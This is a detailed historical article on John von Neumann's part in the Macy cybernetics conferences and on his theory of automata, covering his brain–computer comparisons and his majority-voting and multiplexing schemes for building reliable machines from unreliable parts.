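# John von Neumann at the Macy Conferences and his theory of automata

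## What the documents show of von Neumann's part in the Macy meetings

John von Neumann (1903–1957) was a Hungarian-born American mathematician known for his work on set theory, quantum mechanics, game theory and the design of early electronic computers. In about the last ten years of his life he also worked on a theory of automata. He used the word "automaton" for any system, built or living, that responds to inputs by definite rules, so a calculating machine and a nervous system could both count. He wanted to know how a brain compares with a computer, how reliable results can come from unreliable parts, and how a machine could build a copy of itself.

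Von Neumann took up these questions while he was one of the regular members, or core group, of the Macy conferences, ten meetings held from 1946 to 1953 on feedback in machines, organisms and societies. The Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation paid for them, and the neuropsychiatrist Warren McCulloch chaired them all. The other well-known member was Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Wiener had spent part of the war working on a device to predict the path of enemy aircraft, and came to think that animals and machines steer themselves in the same way, by using the results of one action to correct the next. In 1948 he named the study of such systems cybernetics.

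McCulloch and a young logician, Walter Pitts, had supplied the group with its model of the brain. In a 1943 paper they described an idealised nerve cell, the McCulloch-Pitts neuron, which fires when enough exciting inputs, and no inhibiting ones, arrive together. Since the cell is either on or off, its firing can stand for the truth of a statement. A cell with two exciting inputs computes "and" if it needs both to fire, or "or" if it needs only one, and a network of these cells can carry out a series of logical steps. The historian Tara Abraham links the paper to Alan Turing's earlier work on abstract computing machines and to von Neumann's writings of 1945 and 1951. In the 1945 work, a design report for an electronic computer called the EDVAC, von Neumann described the circuits in terms borrowed from McCulloch and Pitts.

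The distinction between digital and analog devices also came up throughout the meetings. A digital device represents quantities by separate all-or-none signals, as an abacus does with beads, while an analog device uses a continuously varying physical magnitude, such as a voltage or a length. Living bodies use both methods. In *Why the Mind Is in the Head*, McCulloch gave the eye and the ear as examples. The strength of light or sound varies continuously, and the nerve signals it by the frequency of separate impulses.

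### The first meetings and their records

Von Neumann was active in the Macy conferences before published transcripts began and mostly absent afterwards. The printed transactions start with the sixth conference, in 1949. Claus Pias's edition, *Cybernetics* (2016), reprints those of the sixth to the tenth, but the original editors left out the discussions from the tenth. The organisers tried a recording machine at some of the earlier sessions, but McCulloch said "nothing was printable" (quoted in Malapi-Nelson's *Merging the Natural with the Artificial*, 2015). The anthropologist Margaret Mead took notes in a private shorthand that others could not decipher. McCulloch circulated a summary of the first three meetings after the third, and it is still the main document for them, according to the American Society for Cybernetics' *The Macy Conferences*. Much of the remaining evidence comes from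 interviews the historian Steve Heims did long afterwards.

The first conference opened at the Beekman Hotel in New York on the morning of 8 March 1946, and von Neumann gave the first talk. He surveyed the state of digital computers, including his own work. Rafael Lorente de Nó, a neurophysiologist, shared the session and related von Neumann's account to the nervous system, where the all-or-none firing of nerve cells was an obvious parallel to digital computing. Another neurophysiologist, Ralph Gerard, said that the brain works far more by analog than by digital means, and the group was still arguing about this four years later.

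Von Neumann and Wiener also told the meeting that their theories would be useful in economics and political science. Von Neumann had some grounds for saying so, since he and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had published their book on game theory in 1944. No economist or political scientist attended any of the ten conferences, however. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld asked for a separate meeting for social scientists, and the anthropologist Gregory Bateson organised one that September so that they could hear Wiener and von Neumann and consider how the ideas might be useful. Two leading sociologists, Talcott Parsons and Robert Merton, came to it, but neither attended a main conference.

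### The letter to Wiener

On 29 November 1946, less than nine months after he had opened the series, von Neumann wrote to Wiener that the group had probably picked the wrong thing to study. He said he had been troubled for most of the year but had held back because he had no alternative to offer. If that is accurate, he already had doubts when he gave the opening talk or developed them soon after.

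Von Neumann thought the human brain was the wrong thing to study. *Turing and von Neumann's Brains and their Computers*, by Istrail and Marcus, quotes his description of it as "the most complicated object under the sun – literally". He also thought the available theory was no help in studying it. He called the contribution of Turing, Pitts and McCulloch great and positive, but said that once one had absorbed it, "the situation is rather worse than better than before". He objected to its generality. McCulloch and Pitts had shown that, for any function a person can describe completely and unambiguously, some network of their neurons can carry it out. A suitable network could therefore do whatever a brain turns out to do, provided someone can describe it. This means that drawing such a network gives no evidence of how living tissue performs the function, and no observation of behaviour could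 count against the model.

The researcher then has to go back to the microscope and the single cell, whose complexity von Neumann found "overawing". He also thought the methods of neurology were far too coarse. In a passage that Malapi-Nelson reproduces, he compared them to studying the ENIAC, the large electronic calculator built in Philadelphia during the war, with nothing more delicate than a fire hose, or by dropping cobblestones into the circuits.

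Von Neumann considered studying a simpler nervous system, such as an ant's, but thought that this would lose as much as it gained. The digital part, the network of nerve cells, gets simpler, but the analog part, by which he meant the chemical messengers in the body fluids, gets harder to reach. The typical malfunctions are also less well known, and the subject can tell the experimenter less.

So he turned to something simpler than the nervous system. The usual argument for studying many-celled creatures was that a neuron is only one cell, and interesting behaviour needs a great many of them. He replied that a single cell is already complicated. It reproduces, and some cells live on their own as complete organisms. A theory that takes the cell as its basic unit therefore leaves a large part of the problem unexplained. He compared this to engineering. A mature industry builds from intricate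 standard parts that it can mass-produce and adapt to many purposes, so an outsider who wants to understand the industry would do better to study an earlier stage, before those parts existed.

For the earlier stage he proposed viruses, and he mentioned the biophysicist Max Delbrück's work on bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Such organisms, he wrote, reproduce themselves, find their way in an unorganised environment, and move towards food and use it. Understanding one, by his standard, meant knowing it as an engineer knows a machine from a detailed drawing, down to the position of each nut and bolt. He did not think this hopeless, because people manage to understand locomotives, which he guessed have parts numbering in the high tens of thousands, though he admitted he had not counted.

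Malapi-Nelson reads this as a direct attack on Wiener's approach. In 1943 Wiener, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the engineer Julian Bigelow had argued that one can study both animals and machines by their behaviour, however complex, without examining their internal workings. Von Neumann now wanted to examine those workings. He certainly disagreed with them, but perhaps less than Malapi-Nelson suggests, because they had said only that the methods for studying animals and machines were similar "at present", and left open whether they should always be the same.

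Von Neumann consulted Pitts before he sent the letter. He and Wiener probably met in December, but no account of what they said survives, and Wiener never mentioned the letter to anyone. Acquaintances noticed a coolness between the two men around this time. Malapi-Nelson thinks it speculative to blame the letter, and there were other possible causes. For example, Wiener had lobbied MIT to offer von Neumann a post and money for a computer, and von Neumann had used the offer to get the machine funded in Princeton.

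### Delbrück and the Hixon lecture

At the third conference, in March 1947, von Neumann asked the group to invite a geneticist, and he had Delbrück in mind. The letter from four months earlier contains a more immediate motive for the request than the one given by the American Society for Cybernetics, which connects it with his interest in cellular automata. He took those up some years later. Delbrück could not come to the fourth meeting. He attended the fifth, in spring 1948, when the core group expected to make him a permanent member, but he never came back. He later told Heims that the meeting had been "vacuous in the extreme and positively inane".

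That judgement dates from the 1960s, and the American Society for Cybernetics points out that it may have grown harsher over time. The meeting's programme cannot have helped. Mead and Bateson had given the whole first day to language, and the second day included Pitts speaking on the pecking order of chickens. Delbrück had trained as a physicist, but the core group included no physicists and no laboratory biologists working on anything like viruses. Whatever the exact cause, von Neumann's one known attempt to turn the conferences towards his own research programme had failed.

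He next spoke publicly on the subject on 20 September 1948 at the Hixon Symposium, a meeting on brain mechanisms and behaviour at the California Institute of Technology in Pasadena. The talk was published in 1951 as *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. The symposium was not part of the Macy series, but the Macy participants McCulloch and Lorente de Nó attended, and McCulloch also gave a paper.

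Scholars differ over where the automata theory starts. *The New Machine*, a history that sets von Neumann beside Turing, dates it from the Pasadena lecture. Malapi-Nelson puts the turning point two years earlier, in the letter, and sees the request for Delbrück and the lecture as steps in carrying it out. Reproduction in very simple organisms is a theme of both the letter and the lecture, which supports Malapi-Nelson, but the difference in their methods does not. In the letter, von Neumann asked for the position of every nut and bolt. By the time of the lecture, he left the inner workings of the components to others, treated them as "black boxes" with fixed responses to fixed stimuli, and asked what one could build out of them. This is close to the procedure he had warned Wiener about. The letter is therefore good evidence for why he turned to reproduction, but much weaker evidence for the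 kind of theory he went on to write.

### Attendance and absence

The Society's summary, which draws mainly on Heims and on the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, gives this picture of his attendance.

| Meeting | Date | Von Neumann |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | March 1946 | Gave the opening talk |
| 2nd | October 1946 | No absence noted, no contribution noted |
| 3rd | March 1947 | Asked for a geneticist |
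| 4th | October 1947 | No absence noted, no contribution noted |
| 5th | Spring 1948 | No absence noted; Delbrück came as his candidate |
| 6th | March 1949 | Absent, but sent a message |
| 7th | March 1950 | No absence noted, no contribution noted |
| 8th | March 1951 | Absent; listed as having dropped out |
| 9th | March 1952 | Absent |
| 10th | April 1953 | Absent |

The Society records a core member's absence only where a historian happened to mention it, so a blank entry makes attendance likely but does not prove it. Von Neumann's attendance matters most for the seventh meeting, in 1950, because it determines whether he left after 1948 or after 1950. Whitaker (2003), in *The Macy Conferences*, an essay on the myths surrounding the series, says that von Neumann and Wiener missed the last three meetings. This is consistent with von Neumann having attended in 1950 but does not establish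 that he did.

McCulloch gave two reasons for the absences when he opened the ninth meeting. Conflicting schedules had kept several regulars away, and growing secrecy around the projects of some members, von Neumann among them, prevented discussion of relevant work. The secrecy was real in 1952 and could explain von Neumann's silence about weapons or certain uses of computers, but it does not explain his absence from a meeting on brains and machines. He had been doing secret work on the atomic bomb since the war, and this had not stopped him from opening the series in 1946. His automata theory was not secret either, since he lectured on it at the California Institute of Technology in January 1952, two months before McCulloch spoke. Malapi-Nelson suspects that McCulloch's remarks also served to draw attention away from the departure of two famous members.

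Other duties are a more ordinary explanation. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *An Artificially Created Universe*, von Neumann and a group of engineers were designing and building an electronic computer at the Institute, in Princeton, from late 1945. A project of that size takes time, but Bigelow, its chief engineer, still took part in the Macy discussions in 1951 and 1952.

The remaining explanation is that he wanted something the group was not offering. The physicist Heinz von Foerster, who edited the transactions, later described him as an insider who behaved like an outsider, following interests of his own. The letter and the Delbrück episode support this, as does the message of 1949, in which he argued that the brain has too few neurons for neural networks to explain what people can do. This is an inference, since no surviving statement by von Neumann gives it as his reason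 for leaving, but it fits the dates better than secrecy does. The organisers had not given up on him. They held the last conference in Princeton, supposedly for his convenience, when all the others had been in New York, but he did not attend.

### Central or overstated

Whitaker thinks that later writers have greatly exaggerated von Neumann's role, and Wiener's. Neither man attended the 1942 meeting on cerebral inhibition where the main ideas first reached the social scientists, and in Whitaker's account neither did much to set up the series. Malapi-Nelson disagrees about Wiener, who he says helped McCulloch persuade the foundation, but he does not credit von Neumann with any part in that. The Society's summary also calls von Neumann's importance overstated, but Whitaker assembled the Society's history himself, so the summary is not independent support for his view.

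Malapi-Nelson argues the opposite, that historians have treated von Neumann as a secondary figure and have missed how much his criticism damaged the theory at the centre of cybernetics. The claim that cybernetic discussion directly inspired von Neumann's computer design is weak, because the design report dates from 1945, before the first Macy conference, and so drew on the 1943 paper rather than the meetings. The argument about his criticism is stronger. Members spent the first discussion of the sixth conference on a message from von Neumann, who was absent, and McCulloch had to defend his own model against it until Pitts found a mistake in the arithmetic.

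Dupuy's count of the discussions at all ten meetings gives some support to each side. The largest group, 17 of about 54, was about whether one logical model could fit both brain and computer, the subject of the opening session in 1946. But Dupuy associates that topic with McCulloch, and only one discussion dealt with game theory, the work that von Neumann had most reason to recommend to social scientists.

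## How von Neumann compared computers with brains

In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the Hixon lecture of 1948, von Neumann applied his black-box method to nerve cells as well as to the parts of computers. He admitted that the method could show whether his assumptions about nerve cells were convenient but was a poor way to find out whether they were true. In the discussion, McCulloch said he envied von Neumann because his machines came with a blueprint, while a psychiatrist had to work on an "alien, or enemy's, machine".

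Von Neumann compared brains with computers using a component that both contain, the switching organ ("organ" was his word for any basic component). When a stimulus triggers a switching organ, the energy for its output comes from a separate source, so one output can set off several more switching organs. A vacuum tube, the electronic switch in the computers of the time, draws this energy from its power supply, and a neuron draws it from its metabolism.

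### The factor of a million

The ENIAC had about 20,000 switching organs, and von Neumann expected the next machines to have fewer because they would handle memory differently. He took 10⁴ as the typical number for a large computer. For the central nervous system he used the common estimate of 10¹⁰ neurons, and thought the true number might be as high as 10¹¹. By this count, the brain had at least a million times as many switching organs as a large computer.

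He then compared a single vacuum tube with a neuron. The tube took up about a billion times the volume and used about a billion times the power. A tube in a computer could switch about a million times a second, while a neuron needs at least 1/200 of a second to respond and recover, which makes the tube 5,000 times faster. Since tubes at that speed were practically never in use all the time, he thought a factor of 2,000 was fairer.

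If one tube uses as much power as a billion neurons, then in one second the tube can switch up to a million times, while the neurons can fire 200 billion times between them, or 200,000 times as often. With the lower speed ratio, the neurons' advantage rises to a factor of 500,000. Von Neumann rounded more freely, dividing a billion by "somewhat over 1000" and calling the tube less efficient "by a factor of the order of a million".

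He also explained the factor of a billion. A tube controls current in the gap between two of its electrodes, which is about a millimetre wide. The corresponding part of a neuron is the cell membrane, which he took to be about a micron (a thousandth of a millimetre) thick. A ratio of 1,000 in length gives a ratio of a billion in volume. The voltages that control the two devices also differ by a factor of about 1,000, so the electric fields inside them came out the same.

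Later measurements have changed several of these inputs. The 1958 column gives the figures from his last book on the subject.

| Quantity | 1948 | 1958 | Present figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the brain | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ or somewhat more | about 8.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| Thickness of the cell membrane | about 1 micron | a few tenths of a micron | under 0.01 micron |
| Power used by the brain | not given | about 10 watts | about 20 watts |
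| Synapses (junctions) per neuron | not given | 10 to 100 as a correction to the count | thousands |

Von Neumann's neuron count is still acceptable, since 86 billion is within the margin he allowed. His figure for membrane thickness was more than a hundred times too large, so his explanation of the volume ratio fails. With the true thickness, the same reasoning gives a ratio of about 10¹⁵, a million times the figure he wanted to explain. The electric fields no longer match either.

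The figure of a billion does not depend on the membrane. The ENIAC used 150 kilowatts, or about 7.5 watts for each switching organ, while a brain uses well under a billionth of a watt per neuron. On present figures the ratio is about thirty billion, so von Neumann's "million" was, if anything, too low.

Von Neumann thought that materials limited computers, because metal parts separated by a vacuum can touch and fuse if engineers put them much closer together. Silicon transistors removed that limit. They are now far smaller and faster than neurons, and one large chip can hold more transistors than a brain has neurons. But a neuron with thousands of synapses does more than a single transistor, so whether the brain is still the larger machine depends on what one counts.

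### Why he treated the neuron as digital

Von Neumann thought that the body combines digital and analog processes, and his example was the control of blood pressure. A nerve senses the pressure and signals it in separate impulses, which is a digital process. Further impulses make muscles contract, which changes the flow of the blood. This change is continuous, and so analog, and the new pressure acts on the nerve again. He said it would be absurd to deny the importance of the analog part, and that he was leaving it out only to keep the discussion simple.

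Critics had also told him that the neuron is not strictly digital, because a stimulus too weak to make it fire still produces a response, whose size varies continuously with the stimulus. He accepted this, but pointed out that the same is true of relays and vacuum tubes, which everyone regards as all-or-none devices. He therefore proposed a looser definition, in which an organ counts as all-or-none if it behaves that way under the conditions in which it normally works. He admitted that this relied on common sense about what an organ appears to be for, and called the digital neuron a "working hypothesis".

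The distinction between analog and digital machines mattered to von Neumann mainly because of noise. An analog machine that multiplies two numbers gives the product plus a small random error. A digital machine also introduces a small error, because it rounds off, but its designers can make that error as small as they like. The best mechanical analog devices had an error of about one part in 10,000 to 100,000 at each step, compared with one part in ten billion for a digital machine with ten decimal places. Adding an eleventh place makes the digital machine only 10 per cent larger and cuts the error to a tenth.

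### Counting pulses and writing digits

Nerves signal pressure by how often they fire, as in McCulloch's examples of the eye and the ear. In von Neumann's figures, a nerve fires every 8 milliseconds (125 times a second) under high pressure and every 14 milliseconds (71 times a second) under lower pressure. The receiving end can measure the pressure by counting pulses.

Computers represent numbers as digits instead, which takes far fewer signals. Distinguishing a million levels takes up to a million pulses by counting, but only 20 binary digits. However, some digits matter more than others. One lost pulse changes a count of a million by one part in a million, while one wrong binary digit can change the number by half its range. Von Neumann concluded that the nervous system trades efficiency for safety from error, a subject he developed in his later work on unreliable components.

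He considered a simpler explanation, that counting needs less complicated equipment to encode and decode. He doubted that this was the whole reason, because living things are so complicated in other ways. But he was also unsure how much to conclude from the fact that no nerve was known to use digits. His figures also suggest that a nerve that has to signal quickly can send only a rough value, since a million pulses at 125 a second would take more than two hours.

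### What a network can do, and what words can describe

In the lecture, von Neumann also returned to the McCulloch-Pitts theorem, which had troubled him in his 1946 letter to Wiener. He now called it probably the most significant result of the black-box method. In his version, a single exciting pulse is enough to fire some of the cells. This simplified even the original model, since *Logical Calculus for Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943) had noted that no one knew of a neuron that fired after excitation through a single synapse.

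Von Neumann took the theorem to mean that a finite network can produce any behaviour that a person can describe exactly. If someone claims that no mechanism could perform a specific mental function, then on this reading an exact description of that function is enough to prove them wrong.

The result is slightly too strong when stated this broadly. The rule "signal at the end if the message contained as many pulses as gaps" fits in one sentence, but no finite network can follow it for messages of every length, because the count eventually exceeds what the network can store. The later theory of finite automata, devices with a fixed number of internal states, made this limit exact. Piccinini (2004) traces the notion of a finite automaton to refinements of McCulloch and Pitts's formalism. Von Neumann's reading still holds for messages up to any fixed length, which is enough for an animal with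 a limited lifespan.

He was more interested in whether people can describe behaviour completely. It is easy to describe how an organism might recognise a triangle with straight sides. The description gets longer and vaguer as one adds triangles with curved sides, incomplete sides, or only a shaded interior. Recognising triangles is a tiny part of what he called "visual analogy", the general ability to see that two things look alike. He thought the shortest description of this ability might be a full account of the connections in the visual part of the brain. In that case the theorem would still be true but wouldn't help, because a researcher would have to know the wiring before writing the description.

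This was a conjecture. He said that "some results in modern logic" suggested the same thing, but did not say which. The conjecture explains how he could praise the theorem and still think the main problem was unsolved.

### Three objections in Pasadena

Ralph Gerard, who had told the first Macy conference that the brain is mostly analog, asked whether there was a catch in the phrase "put into words". Von Neumann answered that the catch was length. He thought that within perhaps 10 or 20 years people could describe the outward behaviour of the nervous system and then draw a McCulloch-Pitts network to match. But he suspected this network would be much larger than a real brain, and possibly too large for the physical universe. The real task was to find a network that would fit in a skull, run on the body's energy supply and grow under the control of genes.

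The psychologist Karl Lashley thought that von Neumann had exaggerated the precision of living things. He said that an organism's responses scatter around an average, which makes the organism more like an analog machine. A person can estimate the number of books on a shelf at a glance, but needs much longer to count them.

Von Neumann replied that even a rough answer can require great precision in the intermediate steps. Suppose the data are good to 5 per cent and the answer need only be good to 10 per cent, but the calculation takes 100 million multiplications. The rounding errors are random and partly cancel, so the total error is about 10,000 (the square root of 100 million) times a single error. Each step must then be accurate to one part in 100,000, or five decimal places. Later steps also magnify earlier errors, so in practice a machine needs eight to ten places. He suspected that the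 brain faced the same problem and solved it by some unknown technique distantly related to digital computing. The arithmetic is sound, but it applies to the brain only if the brain also works through very long chains of steps, which he had not shown.

Lorente de Nó objected that he could remember what von Neumann had just said, while the McCulloch-Pitts automaton could not. He thought memory requires some lasting change in the system. Von Neumann conceded most of this. He said that one can build a memory from switching organs, but that it is inefficient and there were strong indications that nature does not do it.

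### The disputes of 1949 and 1950

Six months after the lecture, von Neumann sent the sixth Macy conference a message saying that the brain has too few neurons to account for what people can do. According to the American Society for Cybernetics, he had estimated the number of neurons and connections between them, and concluded that the brain must have other resources, such as the chemical structure of the neuron. This looks like the suspicion he had expressed to Gerard, with numerical estimates added.

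The argument pleased the physiologists at the meeting because it made the inside of the cell important again. McCulloch, who defended the model, did not dispute a count of ten billion neurons, because his own paper, *The Brain Computing Machine* (McCulloch, 1949), compared the brain to a digital computer with that many relays.

The Society's summary includes neither the calculation nor the error that Pitts found in it. This kind of argument is easy to get wrong because the answer depends heavily on what one counts. Ten billion on-off cells can hold only ten billion binary digits at any moment, but the number of different patterns they can form is 2 to the power of ten billion. An error in the calculation removes von Neumann's reason for thinking that neurons are insufficient, but it does not prove that they are sufficient.

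The argument about digital and analog returned in March 1950, when Gerard opened the seventh conference with *Some of the Problems Concerning Digital Notions in the Central Nervous System*. He again placed the mind nearer the analog side, which called the McCulloch-Pitts model into question. The debate was lively but frustrated many members. Bateson asked the group to define "digital" and "analog" clearly. He reminded them of the 1947 quarrel over the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler, who explained perception by continuous fields instead of separate signals. Later in the meeting, Gerard warned against mathematical models that no observation or experiment could test.

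The Society's account of this debate includes no remark by von Neumann. His position two years earlier was close to Gerard's on the facts, since he had agreed that the body uses both methods and that even a neuron has continuous responses. They differed over whether one could learn something useful by ignoring these facts for a while.

### *The Computer and the Brain*

Von Neumann returned to the comparison in a series of lectures for Yale University that he became too ill to deliver. In the unfinished text, *The Computer & the Brain* (1958), he revised his figures and included the transistor, which was then starting to replace the vacuum tube. Neurons were now better by a factor of 10⁸ to 10⁹ in size and power consumption, while artificial components were faster by a factor of 10⁴ to 10⁵, so the neuron's overall advantage fell from a factor of about a million to about 10,000.

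He concluded from the same figures that a system with many slow components works best in parallel, handling many items at once, while one with a few fast components works best in sequence. The two methods are not freely interchangeable, because some steps need the results of earlier steps and so cannot run in parallel, and a machine that works in sequence needs extra memory for its intermediate results.

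He also changed his mind about precision. He first repeated the argument he had used against Lashley and concluded that the nervous system should need ten or twelve decimal places. He then said this was worth working out because of its "absolute implausibility". Nerves send quantities as pulse frequencies, usually between 50 and 200 a second, which allows two or three decimal places at most. No known computer could do useful work with so little precision.

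To get around this problem, von Neumann supposed that the brain does not carry out long chains of operations. He called the number of operations that must follow one another the logical depth of a calculation. In computers it can reach 10⁷ or more, according to Shannon's survey *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory* (1958). For the nervous system, von Neumann gave the example of the retina, which substantially reorganises the image in only three successive steps. With so few steps, errors have little chance to build up, and low precision is enough. He thus came close to accepting what Lashley had said in 1948.

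Peters (2018), in *The Computer Never Was a Brain*, argues that von Neumann never thought computers and brains were much alike and spent most of *The Computer and the Brain* on their differences. This reading fits the book better than Ray Kurzweil's foreword to the 2012 edition, which credits von Neumann with establishing the "essential equivalence" of the two.

The estimate of human memory capacity is the weakest number in the book. Von Neumann assumed that each of 10¹⁰ nerve cells takes in about 14 bits a second and that nothing is ever truly forgotten. Over 60 years, or about 2 × 10⁹ seconds, this comes to 2.8 × 10²⁰ bits. Both assumptions push the figure up. History of Information's *The Design of Machines to Simulate the Behavior of the Human Brain* quotes a mid-1950s estimate of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ bits, which allowed for forgetting.

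Von Neumann thought his estimate of the brain's memory was reasonable because the brain also has far more active components than a computer. But the brain had about a million times as many components, while his memory figure was more than 100 trillion times a computer's. His figure also comes to 28 billion bits per neuron, far more than an on-off cell can hold. He therefore considered other places where memory might be stored, listing changes in a cell's threshold, changes in the connections between cells, the genes, and self-sustaining chemical states, without choosing between them. Neuroscientists now mostly favour changes in the connections.

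At the end of the book, von Neumann proposed that mathematics may be a secondary language, like the "short codes" that programmers used for convenience. Short codes relied on a principle Turing had shown, that one computer can imitate another if it has instructions for translating the second machine's orders into its own. Someone who saw only the short code would learn little about how the machine worked. Von Neumann suggested that mathematics may similarly be built on a primary language that the nervous system uses. Human languages such as Greek and Sanskrit are products of history, and he thought that logic and mathematics might be too.

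His evidence was the low precision and low logical depth of the nervous system, since ordinary mathematics depends on exact symbols and long chains of reasoning. The argument makes it likely that the brain does not calculate the way a person does on paper, but it is much weaker evidence of what the primary language is. Von Neumann pointed out that nerves might also carry information in the statistical relations between many trains of pulses, in which case the estimate of two or three decimal places may be too low. He claimed only that the outward form of mathematics is a poor guide to how the brain works, which does not imply that mathematical truths would be different for a creature with a different brain.

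## How reliable results can come from unreliable parts

Unlike a brain, a computer of the 1940s could not keep working when some of its parts failed. In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann attributed this to how much a computer's answer depends on each step. A microphone or a radar set also goes through thousands or billions of small steps, but an error in one affects only a small part of the result. In a computer, he estimated, nearly 30 per cent of the steps could each ruin the whole answer. A typical problem might take 10¹² operations, so the chance of error in each one had to be well below one in 10¹². Engineers considered a telephone relay excellent if it failed once in 10⁹ operations.

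Von Neumann estimated that nerves fire about 10²⁰ times in a human lifetime. The body keeps the effects of any faults small and repairs the damage later, if at all. Engineers instead designed computers to make every error conspicuous, then stopped the machine and looked for the faulty part. They did this because a machine that had begun to go wrong usually got worse, and because they found faults by repeatedly dividing the machine into parts and testing them, which works well only if there is a single fault. Von Neumann called their behaviour "overcaution, generated by ignorance".

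Von Neumann thought that engineers lacked a suitable logic. Formal logic covers whether a result follows in a finite number of steps, even if there are too many to carry out in a lifetime. He wanted a logic that counted the steps and gave each one a small chance of failing. He expected it to resemble thermodynamics, which uses the probabilities of the many states a physical system can be in.

### Three machines and a vote

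In the discussion after the lecture, the biologist Paul Weiss doubted that any machine could have built-in corrections for everything that can happen to a nervous system. Von Neumann began his reply by pointing out that if an engineer builds a second machine to check the first, nothing checks the second, and the two together make more errors than one machine alone.

He then gave an example in which checking does help. Suppose a machine makes one error in 10¹⁰ operations and has to solve a problem of 10¹² operations. It will make about 100 errors, so its answer is worthless. Now suppose three such machines are connected and compare their results after every operation. If two agree and the third does not, all three continue with the majority's result. If all three disagree, they stop.

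This arrangement fails only if two machines err on the same operation. The chance of that is 10⁻¹⁰ × 10⁻¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰ for a given pair, and there are three pairs, so the total is 3 × 10⁻²⁰. Over 10¹² operations the chance of failure is 3 × 10⁻⁸, or about one in 33 million. The calculation assumes that the machines err independently, which would not be true if a power surge hit all three, and that the equipment comparing the results never fails.

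Weiss objected that an engineer can plan for the common errors of a particular machine, but that nervous systems recover from injuries nobody could have foreseen. Von Neumann answered that a designer has to foresee errors only in general terms. If a machine works as long as no resistor is more than 10 per cent off its design value, it will survive any experiment, however ingenious, that keeps the resistors within that range. Likewise, armour plate of a given strength will stop any shell below that strength, whatever gun fires it.

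The reply shows that a designer need not list every cause of damage. But this approach works only where a single measure, such as resistance, covers all the damage. Weiss had started from cases where the network of nerve pathways itself had changed, and von Neumann did not say what would correspond to the 10 per cent in those cases.

### When the voters fail too

Von Neumann dropped the assumption of faultless voting in five lectures at the California Institute of Technology in January 1952, which were published in 1956. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (von Neumann, 1952), he treated error as an essential part of how an automaton works and assumed that every organ gives the wrong output with the same probability ε, independently of everything else in the network.

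Unchecked errors of this kind eventually make a result unrelated to the input. Von Neumann's example was a memory organ that keeps itself firing by feeding its output back to its input. If the organ starts in the right state and has a probability ε of error in each cycle, its probability of being in the right state after s cycles is ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ˢ, which falls toward 50 per cent as the cycles continue. With ε = 0.01, it is only 57 per cent after 100 cycles.

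To control the errors he used the majority organ, which has three inputs and gives the output that at least two of them agree on. Suppose that all three inputs should carry the same signal, and that each is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. Exactly two are wrong with probability 3η²(1 − η), and all three with probability η³, so the majority is wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the organ works, or if the majority is right and the organ fails. Adding the two cases gives

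f(η) = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

With ε = 0.01 and η = 0.10, one vote reduces the error to about 0.037. A second vote, among three separate copies of that result, reduces it to 0.014, and a third to 0.0106. With further votes the error settles near 0.0103, and it can never fall below 0.01 because the last organ in the chain fails that often.

Voting stops helping when ε reaches 1/6. Suppose each input is right with probability ½ + a, where a is its advantage over a coin toss. A perfect vote multiplies this advantage by at most 1.5, approaching that limit only when a is small. The organ's own failures multiply it by 1 − 2ε. The advantage can therefore grow only if 1.5 × (1 − 2ε) > 1, or ε < 1/6. With ε = 0.2, an initial error of 0.10 rises to 0.22, 0.27 and 0.31 in successive votes, and approaches one half.

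Von Neumann called this argument heuristic, because a network that only votes does not compute anything. The inputs of a working organ usually carry different signals, and an error in any of them can spoil the output, so he could say only that the output error is at most ε + 3η. His rigorous construction therefore makes three copies of the network up to a given step, takes a vote on each result, and passes the winning signals to the working organs. The error stays at or below some level η₁ if ε + 3f(η₁) ≤ η₁, which has a usable solution only when ε is below 0.0073. With ε = 0.0041, for example, the error settles at 2 per cent.

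The construction needs an impossible number of parts. Each further step triples the network, so a calculation of logical depth μ takes about 3^μ times as many parts. For a depth of 160, which von Neumann thought quite ordinary, the factor is about 2 × 10⁷⁶, more than the supposed number of electrons in the universe. Shannon preferred this scheme mathematically, because it deals directly with the problem that the parts correcting errors can themselves fail, but he thought it had only logical importance.

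### Multiplexing

The other scheme in the lectures, multiplexing, avoids both the tripling and the limit set by the last organ. It carries each signal on a bundle of N lines instead of one. If at least 93 per cent of the lines are on, the bundle means "yes", and if at most 7 per cent are on, it means "no". Anything in between counts as a malfunction. Von Neumann chose these levels because they gave the best results in his calculation.

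He built the network from Sheffer organs, which fire unless both their inputs are on. The executive organ, the part that computes, consists of N Sheffer organs side by side, each taking one line from each of two input bundles. If both bundles mean "yes" with only 93 per cent of their lines on, the output should be "no", with every line off. But both inputs are on for only 0.93 × 0.93, or 86.5 per cent, of the organs, so 13.5 per cent of the output lines are wrongly on, which puts the signal in the forbidden zone after a single operation. If the organs themselves fail with probability ε = 0.005, the figure rises to 13.9 per cent.

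A restoring organ corrects the level by splitting every line of the bundle in two, shuffling the lines and feeding them in pairs to another row of N Sheffer organs. If a share α of the lines was on, a share 1 − α² is on afterwards, so a level near zero becomes a level near one. A second row reverses this and leaves 2α² − α⁴. With perfect organs, any level below 61.8 per cent falls and any level above it rises. In the example, the restoring organ reduces 13.9 per cent to about 5.2 per cent, even with its own faults included, so the bundle means "no" again.

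The shuffling is necessary because the two halves of a split line always agree, so comparing them corrects nothing. The formulas hold only if the lines that meet at an organ are independent. Von Neumann thought that most complicated rearrangements would work. He suggested numbering the lines in binary and moving the last digit of each number to the front, but did not prove that this works.

The scheme works only if ε is below 0.0107. At that error rate the average output in the example reaches 7 per cent, so about half the results fall in the forbidden zone however many lines there are. Below it, the chance of malfunction falls very quickly as lines are added, because the level of a large bundle is rarely far from its average. For ε = 0.005, von Neumann gave the following chances of malfunction in one multiplexed operation. The last column shows the values that Michael Godfrey, who edited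 the lectures in 2010, recalculated from one of von Neumann's formulas.

| Lines per bundle | Printed in the lectures | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10⁻² | 3.0 × 10⁻² |
| 5,000 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
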